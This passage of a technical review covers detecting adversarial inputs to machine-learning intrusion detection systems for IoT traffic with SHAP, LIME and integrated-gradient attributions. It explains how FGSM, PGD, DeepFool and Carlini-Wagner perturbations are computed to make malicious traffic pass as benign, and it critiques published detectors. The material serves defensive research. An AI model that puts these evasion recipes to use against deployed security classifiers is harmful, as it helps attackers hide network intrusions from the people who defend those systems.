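# Defending AI models against adversarial attacks using explanations in cyber-physical IoT systems

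## Classifiers in connected physical systems, adversarial inputs and attributions

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical objects that exchange data over a network, such as cameras, door sensors, thermostats, smart plugs and factory controllers. In a cyber-physical system, software reads a physical process through sensors and acts on it through actuators, the parts that turn a valve or switch on a heater. A connected thermostat fits both definitions, while a smart speaker belongs to the IoT but controls almost nothing physical. Many of these devices are too small or too cheap to carry much protection of their own, so their owners often monitor the network around them with an intrusion detection system (IDS), which labels traffic as benign or malicious. In much current research, the IDS is a machine-learning classifier.

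An attacker can make such classifiers give wrong answers by making small, well-chosen changes to the input, so that malicious traffic passes as benign. Attribution methods may help defenders detect such attacks. They score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, and these scores often shift when someone has tampered with the input.

### From a sensor to a verdict

*A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* divides an IoT system into four layers. Sensors and actuators form the perception layer, a network layer carries their data, a middleware layer stores and processes it, and an application layer shows it to people. Machine-learning defences usually sit in the middleware because the computing power is there.

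*CICIoT2023* (Neto, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) describes a laboratory at the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity that was wired as a smart home and had its traffic recorded. When a motion sensor there registers movement, it sends a short radio message to a hub over Zigbee or Z-Wave, two low-power protocols for household devices. The hub acts as the sensor's gateway and passes the data on through a network switch. Further along the cable, a hardware network tap copies every packet without slowing it down, and two computers store the copies.

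Scripts then turn the stored packets into flow features, which are numbers that summarise a stretch of traffic. These features include the packet rate, the smallest, largest and average packet length, the time since the previous packet, and yes-or-no entries for protocols such as DNS or HTTP. Several count TCP flags, the markers that packets carry to manage a connection. A SYN flag, for example, marks a request to open one. The scripts average these values over a window of 10 or 100 packets and write one row of numbers per window.

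The classifier receives only a row of values derived from network packets, not the packets themselves. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (Sharma, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the row has 39 entries, and a feedforward neural network maps it to 0 for benign or 1 for malicious. An experimenter can therefore alter the row directly, which is much easier than sending packets that would produce the altered row.

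### The CIC-IoT2023 dataset

The recordings from that laboratory became CIC-IoT2023, a standard benchmark for IoT intrusion detection. The testbed has 105 devices, 67 of which were directly involved in the attacks. The remaining 38 are Zigbee and Z-Wave devices connected to five hubs. Raspberry Pi computers launched 33 kinds of attack against the other devices, in seven families: denial of service (DoS) from one machine, distributed denial of service (DDoS) from several, reconnaissance, web attacks, password guessing, spoofing, and Mirai, a program that recruits devices into a botnet. The benign traffic comes from 16 hours of idling and ordinary use.

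*AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things*, a review of the field, rates this benchmark the most ecologically valid general-purpose one of its kind. However, its setting is a smart home, with devices such as a coffee maker and a robot vacuum cleaner but no industrial plant, so results on it carry over to a water works or a power station only by analogy.

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) counts 46,776,700 rows in the dataset, of which only 1,098,191 are benign, so a program that called everything malicious would be right 97.7% of the time. That makes it less impressive that all five models Neto and colleagues tested exceeded 98% accuracy at telling benign rows from malicious ones. The weakest of them had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms) of only 0.81.

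Researchers also differ in how they divide the rows into training and test sets. Neto and colleagues shuffled all the rows and set aside 20% for testing. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) objects to random splits because neighbouring flows from one recording are near-duplicates, so a shuffled test set contains rows almost identical to those used in training. Its solution is to train on the earlier part of each recording and test on the later part.

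The averaging window is a less obvious problem. Neto and colleagues averaged over 10 packets for benign traffic and the quieter attacks, and over 100 for floods and Mirai, to balance the class sizes. A deployed IDS could not do this, because it would have to know the traffic's class before classifying it. The window size may also leak the label, since a model could learn to recognise the window instead of the attack. The number of packets in the flow had the largest attribution in Sharma and colleagues' classifier, which may be a sign of this.

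### Two meanings of "attack"

Papers in this field use "attack" for both network attacks and adversarial inputs. A network attack is hostile activity against devices, such as a flood of SYN packets that keeps a camera too busy to work. An adversarial input is designed to fool the classifier. For example, if the attacker pads or delays some of the flood's packets so that the intrusion detection system labels the traffic benign, the resulting row of features is an adversarial input.

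A "clean" input is one that nobody has altered to fool the classifier, so it can still be malicious, as an unaltered flood attack is. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, take their attribution vectors from the malicious class, so the "clean" examples in their experiment are ordinary network attacks. A reader who misses this distinction will mistake a claim about detecting altered inputs for one about detecting floods.

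Adversarial inputs also differ from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. With adversarial inputs, the classifier has finished training, and the attacker controls only what goes into it.

### How attackers compute an adversarial input

Write x for the row of features, f for the classifier and δ for the change. The attacker wants a δ that satisfies

$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon .$$

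The bound ε limits how much an attacker can change an input. Under the most common measure, the maximum norm, no single feature may change by more than ε. This convention comes from work on images, where a small ε keeps the change invisible to the eye. People do not inspect flow features by eye, and an attacker who has to send real packets faces different practical limits.

The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

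$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

The loss L grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label y. Its gradient gives the slope of the loss along each feature. FGSM uses only the sign of each slope and moves every feature by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that classifiers are vulnerable because they behave in a largely linear way. If a linear model's score is a weighted sum of n features, with weights of average size m, moving each feature by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by εmn. With 39 features, an average weight size of 0.5 and an ε of 0.1, the shift is 1.95. In logistic regression, that is enough to lower a flow's predicted probability of being malicious from 88% to about 51%. Random noise of the same size shifts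 the score far less because the changes mostly cancel out.

For logistic regression, FGSM gives the exact change that does the most damage within the bound. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unmodified images and 99% on FGSM images with an ε of 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

Neural networks are only roughly linear, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

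$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y))\big).$$

Π is a projection. If a step leaves the region that ε allows, Π moves the point back to the nearest allowed one, which under the maximum norm means clipping each feature. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes the basic iterative method (BIM), which is the same procedure started from the original input. PGD often starts from a random point nearby instead.

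Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established PGD's reputation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They also used PGD for adversarial training, a defence that trains the model on PGD-altered inputs instead of the originals. Their adversarially trained network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, had 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, which was good for its time but leaves plenty of room for other defences.

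DeepFool drops the bound and looks for the smallest change that flips the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a linear classifier that decides by the sign of f(x). The nearest point on the decision boundary lies straight along the gradient, at

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x).$$

If the gradient is (3, 4) and f(x) is 5, then δ is (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1 and brings f to zero. For a curved boundary, the method takes this step, computes a new gradient and repeats until the label changes, with a 2% overshoot to cross the boundary. On the image classifiers that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, its changes were typically about a fifth the size of those from FGSM, and smaller still on the large ImageNet photographs.

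The Carlini-Wagner attack also seeks a very small change to the input. It minimises the size of that change plus a penalty that applies until the label flips.

Sharma and colleagues list DeepFool with FGSM and PGD under a single bound ε. The bound does not quite fit DeepFool, which stops as soon as it changes the classifier's prediction, so a detector tested on all of these attacks is tested on changes of different sizes.

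### What the attacker knows

These methods need the classifier's gradient, so they assume a white-box attacker who knows the model's architecture and parameters. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* describes this assumption as unrealistic in most real cases but useful for assessing the worst case. A grey-box attacker has only part of this information, and a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the model's outputs.

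Black-box attackers have two main options. They can query the target many times and adjust the input according to the replies, though so many queries may attract notice. Or they can train a substitute model, compute adversarial inputs against it and try those on the target. The second option works because adversarial inputs transfer, which means that an input made to fool one model often fools another, as Kurakin and colleagues recount. Keeping a model secret therefore offers only limited protection.

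None of this specifies whether the attacker knows about the defence. An adaptive attacker does, and designs a single input to defeat both the classifier and any detector behind it. The *Holistic Review* uses "adaptive" more loosely, for anyone who tunes inputs to the model's responses. Sharma and colleagues describe a white-box attacker with full access to the IDS, but the three methods they run use only the classifier's gradient and ignore the detector, so they are not adaptive in the stricter sense. They justify the white-box assumption on the grounds that SHAP, their attribution method, needs the model's internals, but this is a requirement for the defender and has no bearing on what an attacker might know.

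### Shapley values and SHAP

Most defences in this field base their attributions on Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a rule for sharing a joint payoff among the players of a game. For a classifier, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff.

For example, an intrusion detection system might compute a score for "malicious" from two features, packet rate and SYN count. The score might be 0.1 with neither feature, 0.5 with packet rate alone, 0.3 with SYN count alone and 0.9 with both. Packet rate would then raise the score by 0.4 if added first and by 0.6 if added second, so the Shapley value averages the two orders and gives it a credit of 0.5.

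| Order of arrival | Packet rate adds | SYN count adds |
|---|---|---|
| Packet rate first | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| SYN count first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The attributions are 0.5 and 0.3. They sum to 0.8, which is the full score of 0.9 minus the starting score of 0.1. This property is called completeness. Each attribution is larger than the feature's effect alone (0.4 and 0.2) because the two features together raise the score by an extra 0.2, which the rule splits evenly between them.

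For d features, with N the set of all of them and v(S) the output when only the features in S are present, the attribution of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to the set S, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The argument for the formula, set out in Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, is that it is the only rule that satisfies completeness, treats interchangeable features alike, assigns zero to a feature that never changes the output, and gives each feature the sum of its separate attributions when two games are added together.

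The formula is hard to use in a working IDS for two reasons. First, it sums over subsets of features, and 39 features have about 550 billion subsets. Second, a neural network needs a value for every feature, so an "absent" feature has to be replaced with something. The usual method takes replacement values from a background sample of other inputs, but this puts features that depend on each other into impossible combinations. In CIC-IoT2023, the total length of the packets, their average length and their number are arithmetically related, so a row that takes one of the three from another flow describes traffic that could not exist. The alternative is to use values that are plausible given the remaining features, but this requires a good model of how traffic features vary together, and it gives different attributions.

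SHAP is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values with a manageable amount of computation. KernelSHAP works on any model by sampling subsets of features and fitting a weighted regression to the outputs. TreeSHAP computes exact values for models built from decision trees. DeepExplainer, the version that Sharma and colleagues use, is for neural networks. It runs a background input and the actual input through the network and compares each neuron's activations. It then works back layer by layer, assigning the difference in output to the neurons and finally the features that caused it, and averages the results over the background inputs. The result is exact for linear models and a fast heuristic for most deep networks.

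The list of attributions for all the features of one input is its attribution vector. Some papers call it a fingerprint.

### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple linear model that gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. The model's coefficients are the attributions. KernelSHAP uses the same kind of regression, with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values. LIME's usual weights do not produce Shapley values, so its attributions need not add up to the classifier's output. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same input can also give different attributions.

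Integrated gradients (IG) uses the slopes of the model. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ (here a reference point, not an adversarial input) to the actual input x and adds up the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt .$$

In practice, a sum over about 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral. Like Shapley values, the scores are complete, meaning they add up to f(x) − f(x′). The two-feature example is f(a, b) = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.2ab, where a and b range from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). With the baseline (0, 0), IG gives 0.5 for packet rate and 0.3 for SYN count. These match the Shapley values here, but the two methods do not always agree.

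Attributions depend heavily on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where a baseline of (0, 0) attributes one half to each feature and a baseline of (1, 0) attributes everything to the second. Both attributions are correct, because they measure the change from different starting points. For flow features, even a zero baseline is ambiguous, because an all-zero row is an empty flow in raw data but the average flow after standardisation.

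Attribution methods often disagree because they involve so many choices. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This disagreement matters less for detecting tampering than for understanding why the model made a decision, since an attribution score can be a poor explanation and still shift reliably under attack. But a detector trained on one kind of attribution vector cannot be expected to work on another.

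### Measuring a detector

A detector, in this field, is a second test that decides whether somebody has adversarially altered an input to the classifier. It usually produces a score and raises an alarm above some threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags. With TP and FN for the adversarial inputs it catches and misses, and FP and TN for the clean inputs it flags and passes,

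$$\mathrm{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \mathrm{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

The same formulas apply to the IDS, but a "positive" there means malicious traffic, so it helps to check which of the two systems a figure describes.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, is the chance that a random adversarial input gets a higher score than a random clean one. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Even a detector with an AUC of 0.99 can be useless to an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 0.5% of flows, if it catches no adversarial inputs until its FPR reaches 1% and all of them from there on.

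A detector's measured performance also depends on which adversarial inputs are in the test. Kurakin and colleagues point out that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification, so a set of altered inputs usually includes some that the classifier still labels correctly. Detecting those counts toward the true positive rate without preventing any harm.

Defenders use attributions in two ways. Some feed the attribution vector to a detector. The detector either learns what the vectors of clean inputs look like or measures how far the vectors move under a little added noise, and it flags inputs that do not fit. Others use attributions to choose which features the classifier should rely on, or to guide its training, so that it is harder to fool. Both approaches depend on an adversarial change to the input also changing the attributions, and there are mathematical reasons to expect this.

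## Why an adversarial perturbation changes the attributions

A linear classifier with three features is small enough to check by hand. Suppose it gives each flow the score

$$f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 1$$

and labels the flow malicious if the score is above zero. The flow (1, 0.5, 1) scores 1, so the classifier labels it malicious. For a linear model with an all-zero baseline, SHAP and integrated gradients both give each feature its weight times its value. The attributions here are 2, −0.5 and 0.5. They add up to 2, which is the flow's score minus the baseline's score of −1.

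An attacker who wants this flow to pass as benign takes one FGSM step with ε = 0.4. The slopes of a linear score are its weights, so the step lowers the two features with positive weights by 0.4 and raises the other by 0.4.

| | Weight | Clean value | Clean attribution | Altered value | Altered attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Feature 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
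| Feature 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Sum of attributions | | | 2 | | 0.6 |
| Score | | | 1 | | −0.4 |

The score falls by 1.4, which is enough to turn the label to benign, and the sum of the attributions also falls by 1.4. Completeness, one of the axioms in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced integrated gradients, forces the two to match. The baseline's output is the same before and after the attack, so

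$$\sum_i \phi_i(x') - \sum_i \phi_i(x) = f(x') - f(x).$$

An attacker therefore cannot change the output without changing the attributions by at least as much in total. In the example, all three attributions move down, so the total movement is exactly 1.4. It would be larger if some had gone up while others went down.

This holds only for attributions that are exactly complete, and LIME's are not. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the usual approximation of integrated gradients may not be complete either.

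A bigger problem is that the detector never receives the original flow. It receives the attributions 1.2, −0.9 and 0.3 and must determine whether they are normal for a flow labelled benign. A genuinely benign flow with the values (0.6, 0.9, 0.6) would produce the same attributions. Completeness guarantees that the attributions change, but the new ones may still be typical of benign flows.

### What attributions can add to the inputs

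Anyone who knows the weights of a linear model can divide each attribution by its weight to recover the input. A detector that works on the inputs can therefore do everything that a detector working on the attributions can. If both detectors standardise their data first, they receive the same numbers, except that the sign is reversed wherever the weight is negative. The attributions can also lose information, because a feature with zero weight always has an attribution of zero, even if the attacker changed it.

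For any classifier, the defender computes the attributions from the input and the model, so they cannot add evidence of tampering. An ideal detector with unlimited training data would perform no better with them. Real detectors have limited data, though, and a good transformation of the input can make the difference between clean and adversarial inputs much easier to learn. Whether attributions are such a transformation depends on how the classifier departs from linearity.

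The mildest departure is a single-layer network, which passes the weighted sum of the features through one curve A, so that F(x) = A(⟨w, x⟩). In logistic regression, A is the S-shaped curve that turns a score into a probability. For such networks, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, give an exact formula for integrated gradients with baseline u:

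$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,u) = \big[F(x)-F(u)\big]\,\frac{(x_i-u_i)\,w_i}{\langle x-u,\,w\rangle}.$$

The formula follows from the slopes of F on the straight line between u and x. The slope along feature i is w_i times the slope of the curve A. The slope of A is the same for all features, so the slopes of F keep the same proportions at every point on the line. Each feature therefore receives a fixed share of the total change in output, equal to its share of the change in the weighted sum.

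In the example, the logistic curve turns the scores of the baseline, the clean flow and the altered flow into probabilities of 0.27, 0.73 and 0.40. The clean flow is 0.46 above the baseline, and its shares of 1, −0.25 and 0.25 give attributions of 0.46, −0.12 and 0.12. The altered flow is only 0.13 above the baseline, but its shares are 2, −1.5 and 0.5, so its attributions are 0.26, −0.20 and 0.07. The shares are larger because the evidence for and against "malicious" now nearly cancels. A detector might use that pattern, but an unaltered flow with mixed evidence would show it too. The attributions still contain no new information, since their sum gives the output, the output gives the weighted sum, and every feature can then be recovered.

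### How far attributions can move

Chalasani and colleagues also connect the size of the shift to the success of the attack. They apply integrated gradients to the loss L instead of the output, and use the altered input as the baseline. For single-layer networks with the usual convex losses, they prove that

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\mathrm{IG}^{L}(x,x')\big\|_1 \;=\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) - L(x).$$

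The largest total attribution an attacker can create within the bound equals the largest rise in loss. In the example, the FGSM step raises the logistic loss from 0.31 to 0.91, and the three features account for 0.34, 0.17 and 0.09 of the increase. So training such a network to keep these attributions small is the same as adversarial training.

*PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024), which describes a detector that adds noise to its inputs, uses the closed form to argue that the sensitivity of integrated gradients is proportional to the sensitivity of the model. This is only roughly true, because the features' shares depend on the direction of the change. Attributions can change even when the output does not. In the example, adding (0.1, 0.2, 0) to the clean flow leaves its score at exactly 1 but raises the first attribution by 0.2 and lowers the second by 0.2.

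Attributions become useful to a detector when the network has hidden layers, because such networks also have interactions between features. The two-feature score from the previous section, 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.2ab, has an interaction between packet rate a and SYN count b. The attribution of packet rate is 0.4a + 0.1ab. If an attacker leaves packet rate at 1 and lowers SYN count from 1 to 0.5, the attribution of packet rate falls from 0.50 to 0.45, even though packet rate itself has not changed. A detector that works on attributions already has the product ab in its input, while one that works on raw features would have to learn that the product matters. A deep network may contain thousands of such interactions.

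There is also an upper limit on the shift. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that for Shapley values of a model with d features,

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\;L\;\|x-x'\|_2 ,$$

where L now stands for the model's Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope it has anywhere. This version applies when the defender replaces absent features with baseline values or with values from other inputs. If the replacements have to be plausible given the remaining features, the limit is higher, and it can be much higher when some features are nearly determined by others. Flow features often are, so these attributions might jump around on clean traffic as well.

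The limit is loose, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. In the three-feature example it allows a shift of 5.5, but the actual shift is 0.92. Still, they conclude that the robustness of attributions "in some sense reduces to model robustness", and their experiments support this. Networks they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had steadier Shapley attributions when the input changed.

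The two uses of attributions conflict somewhat, because a smoother classifier is harder to fool but its attributions also shift less under a perturbation of a given size, which gives the detector a weaker signal. However, the attacker then needs a larger perturbation to flip the label, and completeness still requires the attributions to change by as much as the output does. Hardening the classifier should therefore weaken the detector's signal without removing it.

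### Early observations on images

Researchers noticed the shift in image classifiers before anyone applied it to network traffic. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020) used leave-one-out attributions, which set one pixel at a time to a reference value such as zero and record how far the probability of the predicted class drops. They compared photographs from CIFAR-10 with versions altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack. The attributions of most altered images were more spread out than those of an arbitrary natural image. They chose the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the attributions, to measure this spread and flagged images whose range exceeded a threshold.

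Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region of the decision surface. A simpler explanation may be that the spread of the attributions mostly measures how uncertain the classifier is. When a classifier assigns 99% probability to its answer, removing a pixel can hardly change that probability, so all the attributions are close to zero. Near 50%, the logistic curve is about 25 times steeper, so removing the same pixel changes the probability far more. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the test fails on adversarial inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence, which fits this explanation.

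To address this, Yang and colleagues also computed attributions for neurons in the middle layers, which they expected to retain some uncertainty even when the final output does not. A logistic regression combines the spread of each neuron's attributions into one score. They trained it on 1,000 adversarial images and the 1,000 natural images used to make them, then tested it on another 1,000 of each. The AUC was at least 0.95 for all six attacks they tried, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the handwritten digits of MNIST.

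The results look weaker at a low false positive rate. At a rate of 1%, the detector caught 98%, 86%, 33% and 33% of the Carlini-Wagner images in four combinations of dataset and network. The published figure for the fifth combination is 7%, but it may be a mistake, because the results table repeats the whole row under a different group of attacks.

The detector also depends heavily on its training on adversarial examples. Bhusal and colleagues tested a version without this training, which thresholded the interquartile range of integrated gradients at the output layer. Its average AUC was 0.90 on MNIST but only 0.51 and 0.61 on two CIFAR-10 networks, where guessing would score 0.50. Part of the drop may come from using integrated gradients instead of leave-one-out, which had worked best for Yang and colleagues.

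*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2019) tests the hypothesis that an adversarial input gets its wrong label from a small number of features with high attributions. The test computes integrated gradients, blacks out the pixels with the highest positive attributions and runs the classifier again.

On MNIST, masking the top 20% of attributions flipped the labels of 53% of Carlini-Wagner images, 67% of DeepFool images, 68% of PGD images and 72% of FGSM images, but left the label unchanged for 81% of natural images. On ImageNet, masking only the top 0.4% flipped the labels of between 71% and 97% of adversarial images. The same masking changed the label in 98% to 99.7% of successful attacks that used adversarial patches, which are bright stickers that an attacker could print and place in a scene. The effect was clearest for these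 attacks because most of the high-attribution pixels were in the patch.

This would raise too many false alarms as a detector. Under the same mask, 19% of natural images changed label on MNIST and 33% did on ImageNet. A milder mask reduces these label changes a little, but even with only the top 0.1% masked, 18% of natural ImageNet images changed label.

The test may suit network traffic even less. A photograph has thousands of pixels with overlapping information, so it can lose a few and still be recognisable. A flow in CIC-IoT2023 has 39 features, so masking even one removes 2.6% of them. In the three-feature example, zeroing the feature that contributes most to the decision changes the classification of both flows. The clean flow's score drops to −1 and the altered flow's rises to 0.5, so the test does not distinguish them.

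### SHAP and LIME under DeepFool

The shift in attributions occurs in IoT traffic. In the classifier that Sharma and colleagues trained on CIC-IoT2023, the time between packets ranked 33rd of 39 features by SHAP attribution on clean inputs, but 2nd under FGSM and 4th under PGD. Their attributions for DeepFool are identical to those for FGSM to the last digit, which is implausible for two such different attacks.

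Munilla and Khammas (2026), in *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, made a broader comparison. They asked how trustworthy SHAP and LIME explanations remain when DeepFool alters the input, and they used three datasets:

- BoT-IoT has 19 features in the version they used. Its traffic comes from virtual machines that simulated five devices, including a smart refrigerator and a garage door.
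- N-BaIoT has 115 features from nine commercial devices that researchers infected with the Mirai and BASHLITE botnets.
- Edge-IIoT has 63 features and 14 kinds of network attack, with traffic from more than ten types of sensor, such as water-level and flame detectors.

On each dataset they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and three neural networks: a feedforward network, a convolutional network and a recurrent network (an LSTM). They computed SHAP values with KernelSHAP, using ten cluster centres from the training data as the background. DeepFool requires gradients, so they measured its success only on the neural networks. DeepFool changed the prediction for 84% to 86% of inputs on Edge-IIoT, 80% to 99% on N-BaIoT and over 99% on BoT-IoT.

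One of their measures was sparsity, meaning how far an explanation concentrates on a few features. SHAP was sparser than LIME for all four models on Edge-IIoT, with scores of 0.76 to 0.93 against LIME's 0.54 to 0.78. Results were mixed on the other two datasets. On BoT-IoT, for instance, LIME was sparser for the convolutional network and the LSTM.

A second measure, which they call completeness, is the share of inputs for which DeepFool changed at least one of the top features in the original explanation. It is unrelated to whether attributions add up to the output. SHAP did better than LIME on all three datasets, and its lead was steadier as the perturbation grew. However, the test is easy to pass because DeepFool moves along the gradient, which usually changes nearly every feature at least slightly. The result therefore depends heavily on how small a change counts. Munilla and Khammas describe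 the measure as coarse and report it only as curves.

The most useful measure for a detector is the overlap between the ten highest-ranked features before and after the attack, averaged over 100 inputs per dataset. The last column of the table shows the overlap expected between two random sets of ten features, which is ten divided by the number of features.

| Dataset | SHAP overlap | LIME overlap | Overlap by chance |
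|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT | 0.799 | 0.851 | 0.16 |
| N-BaIoT | 0.319 | 0.431 | 0.09 |
| BoT-IoT | 0.450 | 0.851 | 0.53 |

LIME's top features were more stable than SHAP's on every dataset, and the differences were statistically significant. The gap is striking on BoT-IoT, where SHAP's overlap was lower than chance. After DeepFool attacks, previously unimportant features tended to replace the important ones. In an example from Munilla and Khammas, features describing connection states and addresses replaced maximum flow values, data rate and the number of inbound connections.

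There are reasons to be cautious about these results. LIME's average and confidence interval are identical to three decimal places on Edge-IIoT and BoT-IoT, which could be a copying error. The figure captions give 50 inputs per dataset instead of 100. Munilla and Khammas also write that predictions on Edge-IIoT seldom flipped during the overlap test, although they report an attack success rate of about 85% for that dataset. If most of the attacks in the overlap test failed, the high overlap on Edge-IIoT is weak evidence about successful ones.

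LIME's stability did not make it more faithful to the model. In another test, Munilla and Khammas added an unrelated, made-up feature to the data before training. After the DeepFool attack, LIME ranked it first on BoT-IoT and too high on the other two datasets. SHAP was better at ranking it low.

A detector needs explanations that change completely after a tiny perturbation but stay stable for clean inputs, even though such changes are a nuisance for a security analyst who wants to understand an alarm. By this standard, SHAP looks like the better choice on BoT-IoT, where the attack replaced more than half of SHAP's top ten features but only about 15% of LIME's. On Edge-IIoT, the signal is much weaker with either method.

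Overlap is a crude measure, however, because it ignores the size and sign of the attributions. In the linear example, the first feature has the largest attribution before and after the attack, so the top feature overlaps perfectly even though the label flips. A detector that uses the whole attribution vector might therefore find evidence of an attack in LIME's attributions that the table does not show.

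The study also never measures how much the top ten features differ between clean inputs, which is the comparison needed to tell whether a detector could rely on changes in them. The random sampling in KernelSHAP and LIME alone would produce some difference. On N-BaIoT the difference could be large, because the features repeat similar traffic statistics over five time windows and attribution can easily shift between near-identical features. SHAP's overlap of 0.319 on that dataset would be a strong signal of an attack if two clean flows of the same class usually shared nine of their top ten features, but no signal if they usually shared three.

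## Detectors trained on attributions

Detectors that use attribution vectors to identify adversarial inputs are either supervised classifiers or anomaly detectors. A supervised classifier trains on vectors from both clean and adversarial inputs and learns to tell them apart. An anomaly detector trains only on vectors from clean inputs and flags any input whose vector does not resemble them.

The supervised detector may miss attacks that differ from the ones in its training set. The anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks, but it will also flag unusual but harmless traffic, such as a new device's first firmware update.

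### Supervised detectors

The supervised design goes back at least to Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai's *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (2019). They computed SHAP values for neurons in an image classifier's penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, instead of for pixels. They chose this layer because its neurons represent high-level features. Each neuron receives one attribution per class, so a CIFAR-10 network with 64 neurons in that layer and ten classes gives a vector of 640 numbers. They then trained a small neural network to distinguish the vectors of clean images from those of successful attacks.

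Fidel and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car that PGD altered until the classifier labelled it a cat. Its attributions matched those of ordinary cars in some places and ordinary cats in others. They speculate that an attack can easily change the fragile features of a class but not the robust ones, so the attribution vector contains traces of both classes.

The detector's AUC was 0.97 on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and it stayed at that level on attacks left out of its training. However, each test left out only one combination of attack and distance measure, so the training set could still contain a closely related attack.

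They also did not test whether the attributions were necessary. Only one layer of weights lies between these neurons and the class scores, so if SHAP explains the scores, each attribution is a weight times the difference between the neuron's activation and its average. A detector trained on the activations might have done equally well.

### A detector that depended on its settings

Researchers can also get high detection rates by choosing settings after seeing the attacks. AmI, short for "Attacks meet Interpretability", is a 2018 detector for face recognition. It also uses explanations of the model to find adversarial inputs, though it does not learn from attribution vectors. It identifies the neurons that respond to features people recognise, such as eyes and noses, then strengthens those neurons and weakens the rest. If the network then gives the face a different name, AmI flags the image.

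In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) reran AmI, whose parameter β controls how much it strengthens the chosen neurons. With β at its default of 60, AmI caught 19% of the images in a patch attack, compared with the 97% its developers had reported. With β at 8, it caught exactly 97%. Ma and Ye reproduced all six published detection rates, but only by using five different values of β. A defender who does not know which attack is coming cannot choose β this way.

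The original test set contained only adversarial images, so it could not reveal false alarms. Ma and Ye ran AmI on 6,705 images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack with β set to 5. AmI caught all 1,320 images that had fooled the face classifier, but also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that had not.

The results also varied with the operating system and the deep-learning framework. This evidence is weaker, because each comparison used only a handful of images and the pre-trained face networks also differed between frameworks.

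### SHAP fingerprints of IoT traffic

Sharma and colleagues applied the anomaly-detection design to IoT traffic in November 2025. They merged the first 15 files of CIC-IoT2023, grouped all network attacks into one malicious class and set part of the data aside for testing. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train the IDS on the training rows.
2. Apply FGSM, PGD and DeepFool to rows from the test set to produce adversarial inputs.
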